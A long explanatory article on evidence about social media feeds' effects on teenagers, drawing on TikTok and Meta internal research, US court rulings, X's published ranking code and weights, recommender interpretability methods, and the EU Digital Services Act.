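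The districts' lawyers describe the habit moment as the point where use stops being voluntary and becomes automatic, but the number alone doesn't establish that. It appeared in presentations about keeping more users, so TikTok probably found it by checking how much people watched in their first week and who was still using the app later. People who like the app from the start will watch more and stay longer, even if watching does nothing to form a habit. TikTok could have tested this by showing some new users fewer videos and seeing whether fewer of them came back.

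TikTok's safety staff wrote in 2021 that compulsive use was "rampant" and correlated with increased anxiety and poorer memory formation. The company's own specialists therefore considered the problem serious. The correlation doesn't show that TikTok caused the anxiety, though, because anxious people may scroll more.

### A minute and a half

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors. Teenagers who reach it see a prompt and can continue by entering a four-digit code. In TikTok's test, teenagers' average use fell 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, which is still 47 minutes above the limit, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The press accounts give no margin of error, so the true effect could have been zero.

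The complaint alleges that TikTok had planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. In a test, use fell by far less than the company had expected and approved, according to a passage quoted by Louisville Public Media (2024), but TikTok did not redesign the tool. Reducing screen time was not among its measures of success, but "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage" was, as OPB reported in *States probed TikTok for years* (2024).

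TikTok had stronger options. According to the districts' brief, safety staff proposed a cap that teenagers could not bypass, but the government relations team, which wanted to relieve political pressure quickly, preferred one they could turn off. In the company's focus groups, half of the teenagers wanted a tool that would stop them from ignoring the limit. In China, TikTok's owner ByteDance already locked verified users under 14 out of Douyin after 40 minutes a day and between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The lawyers say TikTok knew that these controls had significantly reduced excessive use, though they give no figures. Testimony in the case confirmed that nothing had prevented ByteDance from offering the same protections in the United States.

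### Clusters of harmful videos

TikTok also knew that a teenager's feed could fill with videos on one harmful subject. After The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 on clusters of videos about depression and eating disorders, someone at the company proposed adding "some diversity" to users' feeds, "but not too much, otherwise users will leave". TikTok introduced the change in 2022, with a limit on how much it could reduce viewing time. The company could identify users caught in such clusters, so it could both measure the problem and act on it. It also gave users a button to reset their feeds, although, according to an internal document, a 15-year-old should not have to do so.

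TikTok's safety staff separately rated the ease of entering a cluster of suicide and self-harm videos in the United States as "HIGH". According to the districts' lawyers, TikTok never dealt with those clusters because the newspaper had not written about them. That explanation comes from TikTok's opponents, but the rating is good evidence that staff recognised the risk.

TikTok knew much less about how this exposure affected young users than about the exposure itself. In one internal risk assessment, TikTok asked whether it was giving young people thoughts of suicide and self-harm that they had not had before. The lawyers cite no study in which TikTok tried to answer that question, though they present it as damning.

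### What teenagers told Instagram

Meta asked its users about their feelings more often and in more detail. The districts' brief describes several large surveys, including these.

| People surveyed | What Meta found |
|---|---|
| 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 | One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves |
| 1,000 teenagers | 23% said they often wasted too much time on Instagram |
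| More than 50,000 Instagram users | 48% of teenage girls often or always compared their appearance with others' |
| 30,000 Instagram users, in May and October 2019 | Teenagers had more negative experiences than adults in 11 of 18 problem areas |
| 4,000 American teenagers, from 2023 | 37% reported unintended or habitual use, and 28% had trouble controlling their use |

These surveys are good evidence that many teenagers had bad experiences, but weak evidence about the cause. In the first survey, 41% of teenagers who had felt unattractive said the feeling started on Instagram. Teenagers can remember where they were when the feeling started, but they can't know whether they would have felt the same without the app.

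Readers can also easily mistake which group a percentage describes. One Meta presentation said the company made body image issues worse for "1 in 3 teen girls". Another gave a similar figure, 32%, but only for girls who already felt bad about their bodies. If the first figure also covered only those girls, and they made up half of all teen girls (an invented share), Instagram would have made body image issues worse for about one teen girl in six.

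Meta's estimate of "problematic use" among Facebook users of all ages varied in the same way. In 2018 it surveyed 20,000 Americans, classed 3.1% as severe cases and 55% as mild ones, and then published 3.1% as an upper limit. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries found a share of 12.5%, which Meta did not publish. That figure included only people who very often felt guilty or out of control and also reported harm to their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. The two samples differ, so the 2019 figure doesn't prove the 2018 one wrong for the United States, but it made 3.1% hard to defend as an upper limit.

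After the press reported on the teenage surveys in 2021, Meta released annotated versions that played down the findings. A researcher who had worked on them wrote privately that they understood why the company had to dispute the causal claim in public, but not why it was so hard, internally, to take responsibility for bad experiences that Meta could do more to limit. The company didn't need to prove that Instagram caused depression before reducing experiences that teenagers said they hated.

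### Project Daisy

Meta did run an experiment on one suspected cause, high like counts, which company research had linked to people comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Project Daisy hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except the person who had posted it. In tests on Instagram, this made both teenagers and adults compare likes less often. It also reduced advertising revenue by about 1% (range 0.1% to 1.9%) and time spent by 0.29%.

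The districts' lawyers quote employees who considered Daisy one of the best-supported things Meta could do for well-being. But documents from Haugen's disclosure show that the research team only tentatively recommended launching it on Instagram, calling the case "a judgment call" because the findings did not strongly support it. Some testers missed the like counts, which had helped them find popular posts. The team advised against launching it on Facebook because older users there cared little about likes, although teenagers had benefited much as they had on Instagram. The lawyers' account includes little about these doubts, so Meta's complaint about selective quotation has some merit here.

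Instagram finally offered the feature in May 2021, turned off by default. Meta explained that some people found hidden counts beneficial and others found them annoying, so it was letting everyone choose. But Meta had measured a benefit from hiding the counts, and it could have offered the same choice with them hidden by default. With the default it chose, only 0.72% of users turned the setting on after its launch, and 3.48% of young users did so between January 2023 and March 2025.

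### Project Mercury

Meta designed a more ambitious experiment in late 2019, code-named Project Mercury. It would ask a randomly chosen group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with others who continued as normal. The market research firm Nielsen would help collect survey answers, records from the two apps and data from people's phones. The researchers wanted to measure well-being, polarisation, news reading and everyday social contact.

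In Meta's pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta then called off further work and attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about the company, Insurance Journal reported in *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to The American Bazaar.

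Meta's objection is reasonable in principle, because people know that they have quit Facebook, and if they have read that it is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and report that they do. But even Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, asked internally whether this could explain the entire effect. Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they expected and checked whether only those who expected to feel better did. It could also have relied more on phone records, which expectations would bias less than answers about mood. The researchers had considered their design much better than those of outside studies, so it is hard to see why Meta had to abandon it instead of fixing its flaws.

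The pilot is still limited evidence. The districts' brief omits the number of participants, the size of the effects, and whether any participants were teenagers. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, which introduces a critics' catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies, says Meta's own researchers took one experiment to show that social media harms mental health. If that experiment is Mercury, the description is too strong for a one-week pilot that Meta's staff disagreed about. Even the full month-long study could not have separated the effect of ranking from that of everything else on the app, a limitation it shares with other experiments in which people left Facebook entirely.

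In December 2020, three months after the pilot results, the US Senate asked Facebook whether it could determine if greater use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression. The company answered "No." The pilot didn't directly contradict this, since it may not have included teenage girls. But Facebook recorded how much people used its apps and had surveyed tens of thousands of people about their feelings, so it could have measured a correlation, and if it really didn't know whether there was one, that was because it had chosen not to find out.

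Meta staff also wanted to test turning on "Take a Break", a reminder to stop after 20 minutes, by default for new teenage users. Managers refused because they thought removing the feature after launch would look bad. Meta instead launched it as an option and announced that, in early tests, more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders had kept them on. That figure excluded everyone who never set them, and only 0.45% of users adopted the feature.

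### Ranking, notifications and endless scrolling

The best-known findings provide little evidence about the feed algorithm itself. Project Daisy concerned the like counts on posts, and Project Mercury concerned the whole app. The districts' lawyers treat ranking, notifications and endless scrolling separately, and the evidence is stronger for some of these features than for others.

Ranking keeps people on the app longer, though more time there doesn't necessarily mean worse health. According to an internal document, the move to a ranked feed led Facebook users to spend 40% more time there each day. A large effect is plausible, since switching the ranked feed off in the 2020 election experiment cut people's time on Facebook by about a fifth.

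Meta also found that, for one in ten teenagers on Instagram, 57% of the recommendations on Explore, the app's page of suggested posts, were likely to make viewers compare their looks unfavourably with other people's. Staff were building software to recognise such posts so that Instagram could stop recommending them to vulnerable teenagers. A witness testified that Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, did not approve the project. It would have changed what these teenagers saw, and Meta could have used it to test whether they felt better as a result.

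Another document gives the limits on how much a ranking change could worsen Meta's safety metrics, which were 0.24% for teenagers and 0.1% for users in general. Meta's expert conceded that the looser limit could plausibly be read as less protective of teenagers than it should be. The difference could have an innocent statistical explanation, since teenagers are a smaller group and measurements of them are noisier. Either way, Meta routinely checked how ranking changes affected teenagers' exposure to harmful material, so it had some understanding of what its feed was doing.

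Notifications are a more direct possible cause of lost sleep. Meta found that 43.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week opened it at least once between midnight and 4 a.m. Among those who spent at least 25 minutes there every night, over a third of that use came in sessions that began within five minutes after a notification arrived. Some would have opened the app anyway, so notifications may have caused less than a third of that use. TikTok considered silencing notifications during school hours, estimated how many daily users it would lose, and decided against it.

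The evidence on autoplay and endless scrolling is weaker. Meta interviewed 24 Facebook users, chosen because they had trouble controlling their use, and one of them blamed videos that start automatically. Meta's researchers also listed endless scrolling among features that could encourage compulsive use, but the lawyers describe no test of a feed that ends.

It may also be impossible to say how much of the harm each feature causes. Suppose a teenager would use an app for 30 minutes a day with neither notifications nor ranking, 35 with notifications alone, 50 with ranking alone and 70 with both. Removing notifications from the full app would cut use by 20 minutes, and removing ranking would cut it by 35. Removing both would cut it by 40 minutes, not 55, because ranking keeps people on the app after notifications bring them in. Meta also uses ranking algorithms to select notifications, which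 makes the two even harder to separate. Companies could measure the effect of each combination by turning the features on and off for different groups and asking everyone about mood and sleep.

### What the judges ruled before trial

The difference between features matters a great deal in American law. More than 1,600 plaintiffs had joined the Los Angeles cases by January 2026, according to *Landmark 2026 Social Media Cases* (2026), a fact sheet from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project. The fact sheet listed the first personal injury trial in Los Angeles for 27 January and the first school district trials for June.

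The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already excluded from the case much of what critics blame. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the design choices that the school districts cannot sue over, including algorithms that promote addictive engagement, endless feeds and the timing of notifications. These are protected by the constitutional right to free speech and by Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for publishing what others post. The districts can still sue over weak age checks and parental controls, the lack of optional time limits and obstacles to deleting an account. They can also argue that the companies failed to warn people about known risks of addiction, including risks from the protected features.

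A jury in such a case could therefore hold a company liable for failing to warn parents about its ranking, but not for the ranking itself. A verdict about parental controls would be even weaker evidence of whether the feed harmed anyone.

In February 2026 the judge allowed the case brought by Breathitt County, a rural Kentucky school district, to proceed. She ruled that a jury could reasonably infer that the features still open to challenge were a substantial cause of the district's costs. At that stage a judge has to interpret the evidence in the plaintiff's favour, so she did not decide whether the district was right.

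She also refused to rule for Meta before trial in a separate case brought by state attorneys general, who accuse the company of deceiving the public. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, notes that neither side had identified the statements at issue in the deception claims. The judge ordered the states to identify them before trial and did not decide whether any were false. Those statements are needed to compare what Meta knew with what it told the public.

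Kentucky is suing TikTok, alleging that it designed its recommendations, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications to exploit young people's vulnerabilities, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can’t Scroll Past Kentucky’s Lawsuit*. In February 2026 a state judge refused to dismiss the case, in the Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss*, so the state can now try to prove its allegations. TikTok disputes them and has said it stands by its safety efforts. It also faces a European case over its design.

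### Whether the average teenager is worse off

Outside researchers disagree about how much harm social media does to young users. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that the harm is large enough to change the mental health of whole populations. Researchers at Oxford University, the University of California, Irvine, and Britain's Medical Research Council have found little evidence of a link between social media use and mental health.

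Many of the figures in this debate are correlations. An expert report cited by the districts' lawyers found that teenagers who used social media for three to six hours a day had a 60% higher risk of problems such as anxiety and depression. If 10 in 100 teenagers would otherwise have such problems, that means 16 in 100. But in a 2020 model by an Instagram researcher, problematic use and poor mental health each made the other worse. Some of the extra six might therefore be using social media more because they were already unwell.

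The average effect can also be small even if a minority is seriously harmed. Suppose a fifth of teenagers become worse off by 0.2 standard deviations and the rest become better off by 0.05. The average change is then zero (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 × 0.05). Such a group may exist, since one in five teenagers in Meta's surveys said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Meta could test whether they were right by changing the feeds of a random selection of teenagers who give that answer, then comparing their mood and sleep with the others' over several months.

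## What X's published code shows, and what lies inside the trained model

Lawsuits made Meta's and TikTok's internal research public, whereas X has voluntarily published much of the code behind its feed. Elon Musk released the first version on 31 March 2023, five months after buying the company. He promised to publish "literally everything that contributes to showing a tweet" within weeks, according to DW's *Twitter reveals code showing why tweets pop-up*. Publication has taken much longer and is still incomplete, but since August 2026 it has included X's ranking weights. Outsiders can now see how X turns predictions into a score and can watch it adjust the weights, but they can see much less of the trained model that makes the predictions.

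### The older code and its gaps

Twitter's 2023 release contained 322,724 lines of code in 4,541 files, according to *Liveblog* (2023), a running commentary from the software company Sourcegraph. Much of it consisted of rules that a programmer could read. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes one that boosted tweets from people who paid for a blue checkmark, multiplying their scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. A programmer could therefore learn that Twitter was selling reach without examining a trained model.

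The weights were harder to establish. In the main code, each weight defaulted to zero, and Twitter's own computers would replace the zero with the real value. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a separate repository listed 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the tweet's author then responded to. Readers couldn't check whether the live feed still used those numbers, and they didn't have the trained model or the data behind it. In CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, the researcher Sol Messing called the release heavily redacted, though he saw no sign that the published parts were fake.

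X made only two substantial updates to this repository, in July 2023 and September 2025, although Musk had said the algorithm changed every day or two. By the second update, the repository had grown to about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer read only part of it, starting from the code that assembles the finished feed and following each decision backwards until it either ended in published code or depended on something X had withheld. They found 13 such omissions, including the ranking models and the real values of all 30 ranking weights.

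Several of the gaps in the published code involved Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. The 2025 code could attach 13 Grok labels or other annotations to a post, including "spam", "low quality" and a political leaning, and could remove posts that Grok classified as violent or spam. It did not define any of these terms. A reader could see what happened to a post labelled spam, but not why it got that label or how often Grok's labels were wrong.

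According to a comment in the code, X used the political label only to collect statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking rule that acted on it. But if X turned the function on, the system could record how many left-wing and right-wing posts each viewer received. X could therefore measure the political balance of individual users' feeds, a capability Twitter did not report having in its 2021 audit. The code doesn't show whether anyone used this function.

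The live part of the 2025 code no longer contained explicit boosts for paying accounts. The ranking model still received each author's checkmark status as an input, so paying could still affect reach, but the code did not show how much or in which direction. X could find out by scoring the same posts twice, changing only the checkmark status.

Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to old settings in code that the 2025 feed no longer used. The old settings included a rule that let paying accounts reach strangers more easily. Anyone who searched the repository for such rules without checking whether they still ran could have accused X of something it had stopped doing.

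### Why the 2026 code was so much shorter

Musk said the feed had been "purely AI" since November 2025, as Social Media Today reported, so the September code was out of date within about two months. X published its replacement on 19 January 2026 in a new repository with about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines, according to Paul's *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*.

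The new ranker is a transformer adapted from Grok. X wrote in the repository's description that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and uses a second model to find promising posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It removes duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. The transformer then predicts 15 actions for each remaining post, from liking and replying to blocking or reporting the author, and the system combines the predictions in a weighted sum, as most feeds do. January's release listed the actions but didn't include their weights or a trained model.

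Code is less informative when a learned model replaces written rules. Anyone reading the old rule for paying accounts, "multiply by 4," could see what it did. In a learned model, the checkmark would be one input among many, and its effect would depend on numbers set during training. The published code only describes how to multiply the inputs by those numbers, so it would be the same whether the model had learned to promote paying accounts, bury them or ignore them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the 2023 release, training data matters more than code because two models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

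X can therefore change its feed considerably without changing a line of code, so someone who compared the code before and after could miss the change. In October 2026 Musk announced one new model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post and another that searches for posts people read to the end. X did not disclose how much either would affect the feed, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

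The January release was short partly because of the learned model and partly because X had left a lot out. X's next major release, in August 2026, made the repository 10 to 15 times larger, although a transformer still did the predicting. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes TechCrunch's report that the additions included filters, details of the ranking system and the weights.

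| Release | What a reader can establish | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Stages, hand-written rules, boosts for paying accounts, one documented set of weights | Trained models, training data, confirmation of the weights in use |
| September 2025 | Which signals and filters exist, and where Grok's labels enter | Trained models, all 30 weights, definitions of Grok's labels |
| January 2026 | Stages, 15 predicted actions, list of filters | Trained model, training data, weights |
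| May 2026 | The same, plus a small trained model that outsiders can run | The weights |
| August 2026 and later | Weights, adjustments after scoring, rules on what strangers may see | Training data, Grok systems that predict rule-breaking |

X withheld the Grok systems so that spammers could not learn to evade them, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. That concern is legitimate, but withholding the systems leaves outsiders unable to check some of the decisions most likely to hide a post.

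### The numbers people still set

The August code contains many numbers and rules that people chose, although X had earlier described the system as almost free of them. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, reports weights including 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for reporting it.

Many people misread that last number as meaning that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5). The weights multiply predictions about a particular viewer, not the likes and reports a post has already received. Suppose X's model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it:

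score = (0.5 × 0.10) − (234 × 0.0001) = 0.05 − 0.0234 = 0.0266

The small chance of a report cuts the post's score for this viewer by nearly half. The post would rank higher for another viewer who had almost no chance of reporting it. The weight has to be large because reports are so rare that the model's predictions of them would otherwise hardly affect the score.

X then adjusts the total. It multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from followed accounts. Further posts by the same author count for 62.5%, 43.75% and about 34% of their original scores. These figures fit a simple formula, where n is the post's place among that author's posts:

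multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

Each post keeps at least a quarter of its score, however many posts its author writes. X also gives one post from a little-known author a chance of appearing around fifteenth place. X uses a separate set of rules to decide whether a post may appear at all, and 26 of these checks apply only when the viewer doesn't follow the author. X added a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections to deal with that country's electoral law.

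All this is strong evidence that X has control over which posts people see, even if its engineers don't know why the transformer predicts that a particular person will reply to a particular post.

The published code also lets readers check Nikita Bier's account of one change. He said that a 15-fold boost for predicted replies to friends' posts had cut infuriating posts by an order of magnitude, 404 Media reported. The code does have a bonus for original posts by people the viewer follows who follow the viewer back, but it adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, for a total of 20, which is a fourfold increase. Unless X had already reduced the bonus, Bier overstated the boost.

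Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of replying. If the post comes from an account that doesn't follow the viewer back, it scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. If it comes from a mutual follower, it scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. The bonus could reduce infuriating posts from strangers by ranking friends' posts above them. X has not given outsiders the measurements needed to check that the bonus reduced those posts by an order of magnitude, or whether friends began provoking one another instead.

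Since August, readers have also been able to track changes in the weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Peter Mick, who writes about X's releases for people who want more reach, records five successive values for the "not interested" button: −43.2, −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The first two steps increased the size of the weight by exactly 10%, and the last by almost exactly 5%. These round percentages suggest that people are increasing the weight a little at a time and watching the results.

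Mick's conclusion that the button now lowers a post's score more is true compared with a report, whose weight has stayed at −234, but not compared with a like. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 in August to 0.708 by December, so the button's penalty fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. A ranking depends on the weights relative to one another, so a reader who follows only one can get the direction of a change wrong.

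Published code also doesn't always show which parts are switched on. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, clicks or shares, and by December the system was looking up those labels for the top 200 candidates. According to X's description, a post with the reply label gets no points for predicted replies. Mick could not find the last switch that would turn this rule on, but he reasonably guessed that it was on. If he is right, X has a way to reduce one harm of rewarding replies without reducing the reward for ordinary conversation.

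Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. X let some outside researchers review the August code before its release, and it is testing a tool that shows a random selection of users whether X has labelled their accounts or posts. Social Media Today reported that the accounts must be at least a year old. The tool lets some users compare their labels with the published rules, but it can't show that X applies the same rules to every post without exception.

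### Musk's own posts

Musk reportedly gave his own posts such treatment in February 2023. The newsletter Platformer, citing people at the company, reported that engineers had raised the ranking of his tweets by a factor of 1,000 after a tweet by President Biden about the Super Bowl drew more views than Musk's. Engineers can do this without understanding the trained model, because they can multiply a score after the model has made its predictions.

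About six weeks later, programmers found the label "author_is_elon" in the newly published code, along with labels for Democrats, Republicans and "power users". Anil Dash, the chief executive of the software company Glitch, told Fortune (2023) that the explanation was probably boring. The labels alone are weak evidence of a boost, since a company may want to count how often it shows certain groups of authors. But if managers use those counts to reject any change that reduces the owner's reach, the feed will gradually favour him even without a rule that names him.

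The evidence for a second boost, in 2024, comes from outside the company. Graham and Andrejevic, two media researchers at Australian universities, compared how posts by Musk and other prominent political accounts performed before and after 13 July 2024, the day a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Musk endorsed Trump. The data covered more than 56,000 posts, according to The Independent. Graham later wrote that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after that date, likes by 186% and reposts by 238%, far more than for the other accounts. The Republican-leaning accounts in the study also gained.

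The researchers wrote that this might indicate a change to the algorithm. But Elon Musk, the richest man in the world, had just endorsed Donald Trump, who had survived an assassination attempt, so many people would have wanted to read Musk's posts under any ranking. Other accounts are a poor comparison because none of them had done anything similar that day.

Views of Musk's posts grew to 2.38 times their earlier level, likes to 2.86 times and reposts to 3.38 times. Each view was therefore about 20% more likely to bring a like (2.86 ÷ 2.38 ≈ 1.20) and 42% more likely to bring a repost. If X had pushed the posts at people who didn't care about them, those rates should have fallen. Their rise fits a surge of real interest better, although X could also have caused it by boosting the posts only among his admirers.

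A surge of interest would also have affected the ranking without anyone's intervention, because a system that learns from engagement gives more reach to an author who suddenly gets more engagement. An expert quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026) thinks the whole feed leans right for this reason, without instructions from Musk, much as Quattrociocchi suggested about the 2023 experiment. But X's staff decide how much a reply counts, and the bonus for friends' posts shows that they can change it.

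X could settle the question about 2024 with its own records. It could check whether anyone changed a setting that affected Musk's account around 13 July, or run the rankers from 12 and 14 July on the same viewers and posts. If both rankers gave his posts the same scores, the increase came from the public. Tech Policy Press called the 2024 findings preliminary, and they are much weaker evidence than the report about 2023. If Platformer's sources were right, the 2023 boost alone shows that the owner of a feed can make it show people what he wants.

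### Looking inside the model

None of these numbers shows why the model predicts that one viewer will reply and another will scroll past. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining a trained model's internal workings to see what it has learned.

The simplest method is attribution, which divides a result among the inputs that produced it. For X's final score, this is easy arithmetic. If a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying, and the other predictions are negligible, the like contributes 0.10 and the reply 0.05, so two-thirds of the score comes from the predicted like.

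Explaining the 20% is harder. An engineer can delete one event from the viewer's history, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes. The result is easier to interpret because X's transformer scores each post without reference to the other candidates. But suppose the viewer once liked two similar cooking videos, and either like is enough for the model to predict an interest in cooking. Deleting just one won't change the prediction, so the engineer has to delete both to see that they mattered. Engineers can test many combinations of events, but a history of 1,000 events has too many to test them all.

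Attribution also explains only one prediction at a time. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that such methods typically don't reveal how the model organises what it has learned. Recommenders represent each user and each post by an embedding, a list of numbers produced in training. X's system finds posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by looking for embeddings that match the viewer's. An embedding might contain 256 numbers, with no labels to show what each one represents.

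Researchers can test whether embeddings contain a particular kind of information by probing them. They might ask 10,000 users which party they support, then use 8,000 of them to train a simple program to predict a user's party from their embedding. If the program is right for 90% of the other 2,000, and the parties are equally common, the embeddings contain information about political leaning, even if nobody gave the model that information. Embeddings are likely to contain it in any model that learns from which political accounts people read.

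But information can be present in an embedding without affecting the ranking. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to change the part of the embedding that indicates a party, keep the rest the same and see whether different posts rank highest. A probe also finds only what researchers thought to look for.

Sparse autoencoders can suggest features that nobody thought of in advance. They address a common difficulty in reading embeddings, which is that a model may store more concepts than it has numbers, so each number takes part in several concepts. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, and the model represents football as (1, 0), politics as (0, 1) and cooking as (0.6, 0.8). A user with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) could be moderately interested in both football and politics, or could simply like cooking. An engineer who looked at each number separately would probably choose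 the wrong explanation.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each embedding from a long list of possible features while using only a few of them. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a paper on recommenders' bias towards popular items, describes one in two steps. Written slightly more simply, they are:

a = the K largest values of ReLU(W₁(x − b)), with all others set to zero

x̂ = W₂a + b

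Here x is the original embedding, a is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the rebuilt embedding. ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training chooses W₁, W₂ and b mainly to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂. The limit of K features means that each embedding must be rebuilt from only a few features. In the cooking example with K = 1, the cooking feature rebuilds the embedding perfectly. Politics alone would leave an error of at least 0.36 (0.6²), and football alone at least 0.64 (0.8²).

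People then have to name the features, usually by looking at the users or items for which each is strongest. They can easily get this wrong, because a feature that seems to represent football might instead represent young men in Manchester. Whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild also remains unexplained, even though the ranker may be using it.

Once researchers have found a feature, they can also try to steer the model by changing it. Suppose the autoencoder has split another user's embedding, (1.6, 0.8), into one unit of football and one of cooking. Setting cooking to zero leaves (1, 0), and the recommender should suggest only football. Lowering the embedding's second number instead would also change the model's estimate of the user's interest in politics. Steering also tests whether the feature's name fits. If turning down "cooking" also removes gardening videos, the name was too narrow.

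Researchers have begun to apply this method to recommenders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones. Many of these models, like X's ranker, are transformers. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to make recommendations steerable in systems that learn from similarities between users. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) treats a user's embedding as a combination of several recognisable patterns of behaviour.

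A platform could turn such features into controls. A user could turn down a whole subject instead of pressing "Not interested" on one video after another. An engineer could look for a feature that responds to insults and reduce it for everyone. But tests on stored data could show only whether the list of recommendations changes as intended. The platform would have to test the change on its live feed to learn whether people see fewer insults and still want to use the app. It would also have to recheck the features after retraining, which can change what they mean. X's description of its feed doesn't mention such a tool.

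Outsiders can practise on a "mini" version of X's ranker, which X published in May 2026, trained and ready to run (X, 2026). It has embeddings of 256 numbers and two transformer layers. Researchers could probe it for political leaning or train a sparse autoencoder on it. Anything they found would be worth looking for in the model X actually uses, though that model may have learned something different.

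### What a fully readable model would settle

If engineers could read a feed's trained model as easily as its code, they could explain why a particular post came first by tracing its score through the weights to the predictions, and from there to events in the viewer's history. They could find out whether the model inferred people's politics and used this to rank posts, and whether paying for a checkmark still raised a post's ranking. If a feed favoured one party, they could tell whether the model scored that party's posts higher because of their politics or only because it predicted that people would reply to them.

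That last answer would also help a company decide what to change. A model that had learned to associate one party with quality would need different training, while a feed that rewarded arguments might only need a lower weight for replies. Twitter could not tell these two cases apart in 2021.

But even perfect knowledge of the model would not show how the feed affects society. The model is trained to predict whether a viewer will reply to an angry post, but not whether a year of angry posts will make that viewer hate the other party. The effect also depends on how politicians and publishers respond, which Facebook's engineers did not foresee in 2018 even though they could read every weight in their points scale.

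## What European law lets auditors and researchers see, and what more they would need

X decides what to publish about its feed and can stop at any time. The European Union has tried to take that decision away from the largest platforms. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to them since August 2023, requires them to assess what their recommender systems do, pay for independent audits, and share data with regulators and approved researchers. By December 2026 the law had led to many reports and some serious accusations, but few new measurements of how a feed affects its users.

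### What the law requires

The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and X. Under Article 34, these companies must assess "systemic risks" every year. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists four kinds: illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, threats to public debate, elections and security, and harm to public health and minors, including their mental wellbeing. Companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks and, under Article 35, take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Many of these risks are effects on people rather than exposure to content, so these duties presuppose that a company can find out how its feed affects its users and act on what it finds.

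Article 37 requires the company to hire an independent firm to audit it every year. According to the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, auditors can demand access to computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, has comparable access, through its inspection powers under Article 69. Article 38 requires the company to offer at least one version of each feed that does not use profiling (predicting a person's interests from their personal data). That version could be chronological or show everyone the same popular posts.

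Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires companies to give regulators data on request and to explain how their recommender systems work and how they test them. It also gives researchers two ways to get data, described in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers who want public posts ask the company directly. Those who want private data, such as records of what the feed showed people, apply to a national regulator, which vets them and can order the company to cooperate. Most of these orders will have to come from the Irish regulator, because most large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

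### What the risk assessments measured

In its 2025 assessment, TikTok grouped extended use, repeated exposure to similar videos, social comparison and dangerous challenges into one risk category, which it rated Medium-High before its safety measures and Medium after them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) found that TikTok's evidence did not support the lower rating. TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main measure against repetition is "dispersion", software that breaks up runs of similar videos that are permitted but may do harm in large numbers. The number of removals can't show whether a teenager still gets five permitted videos in a row about sadness.

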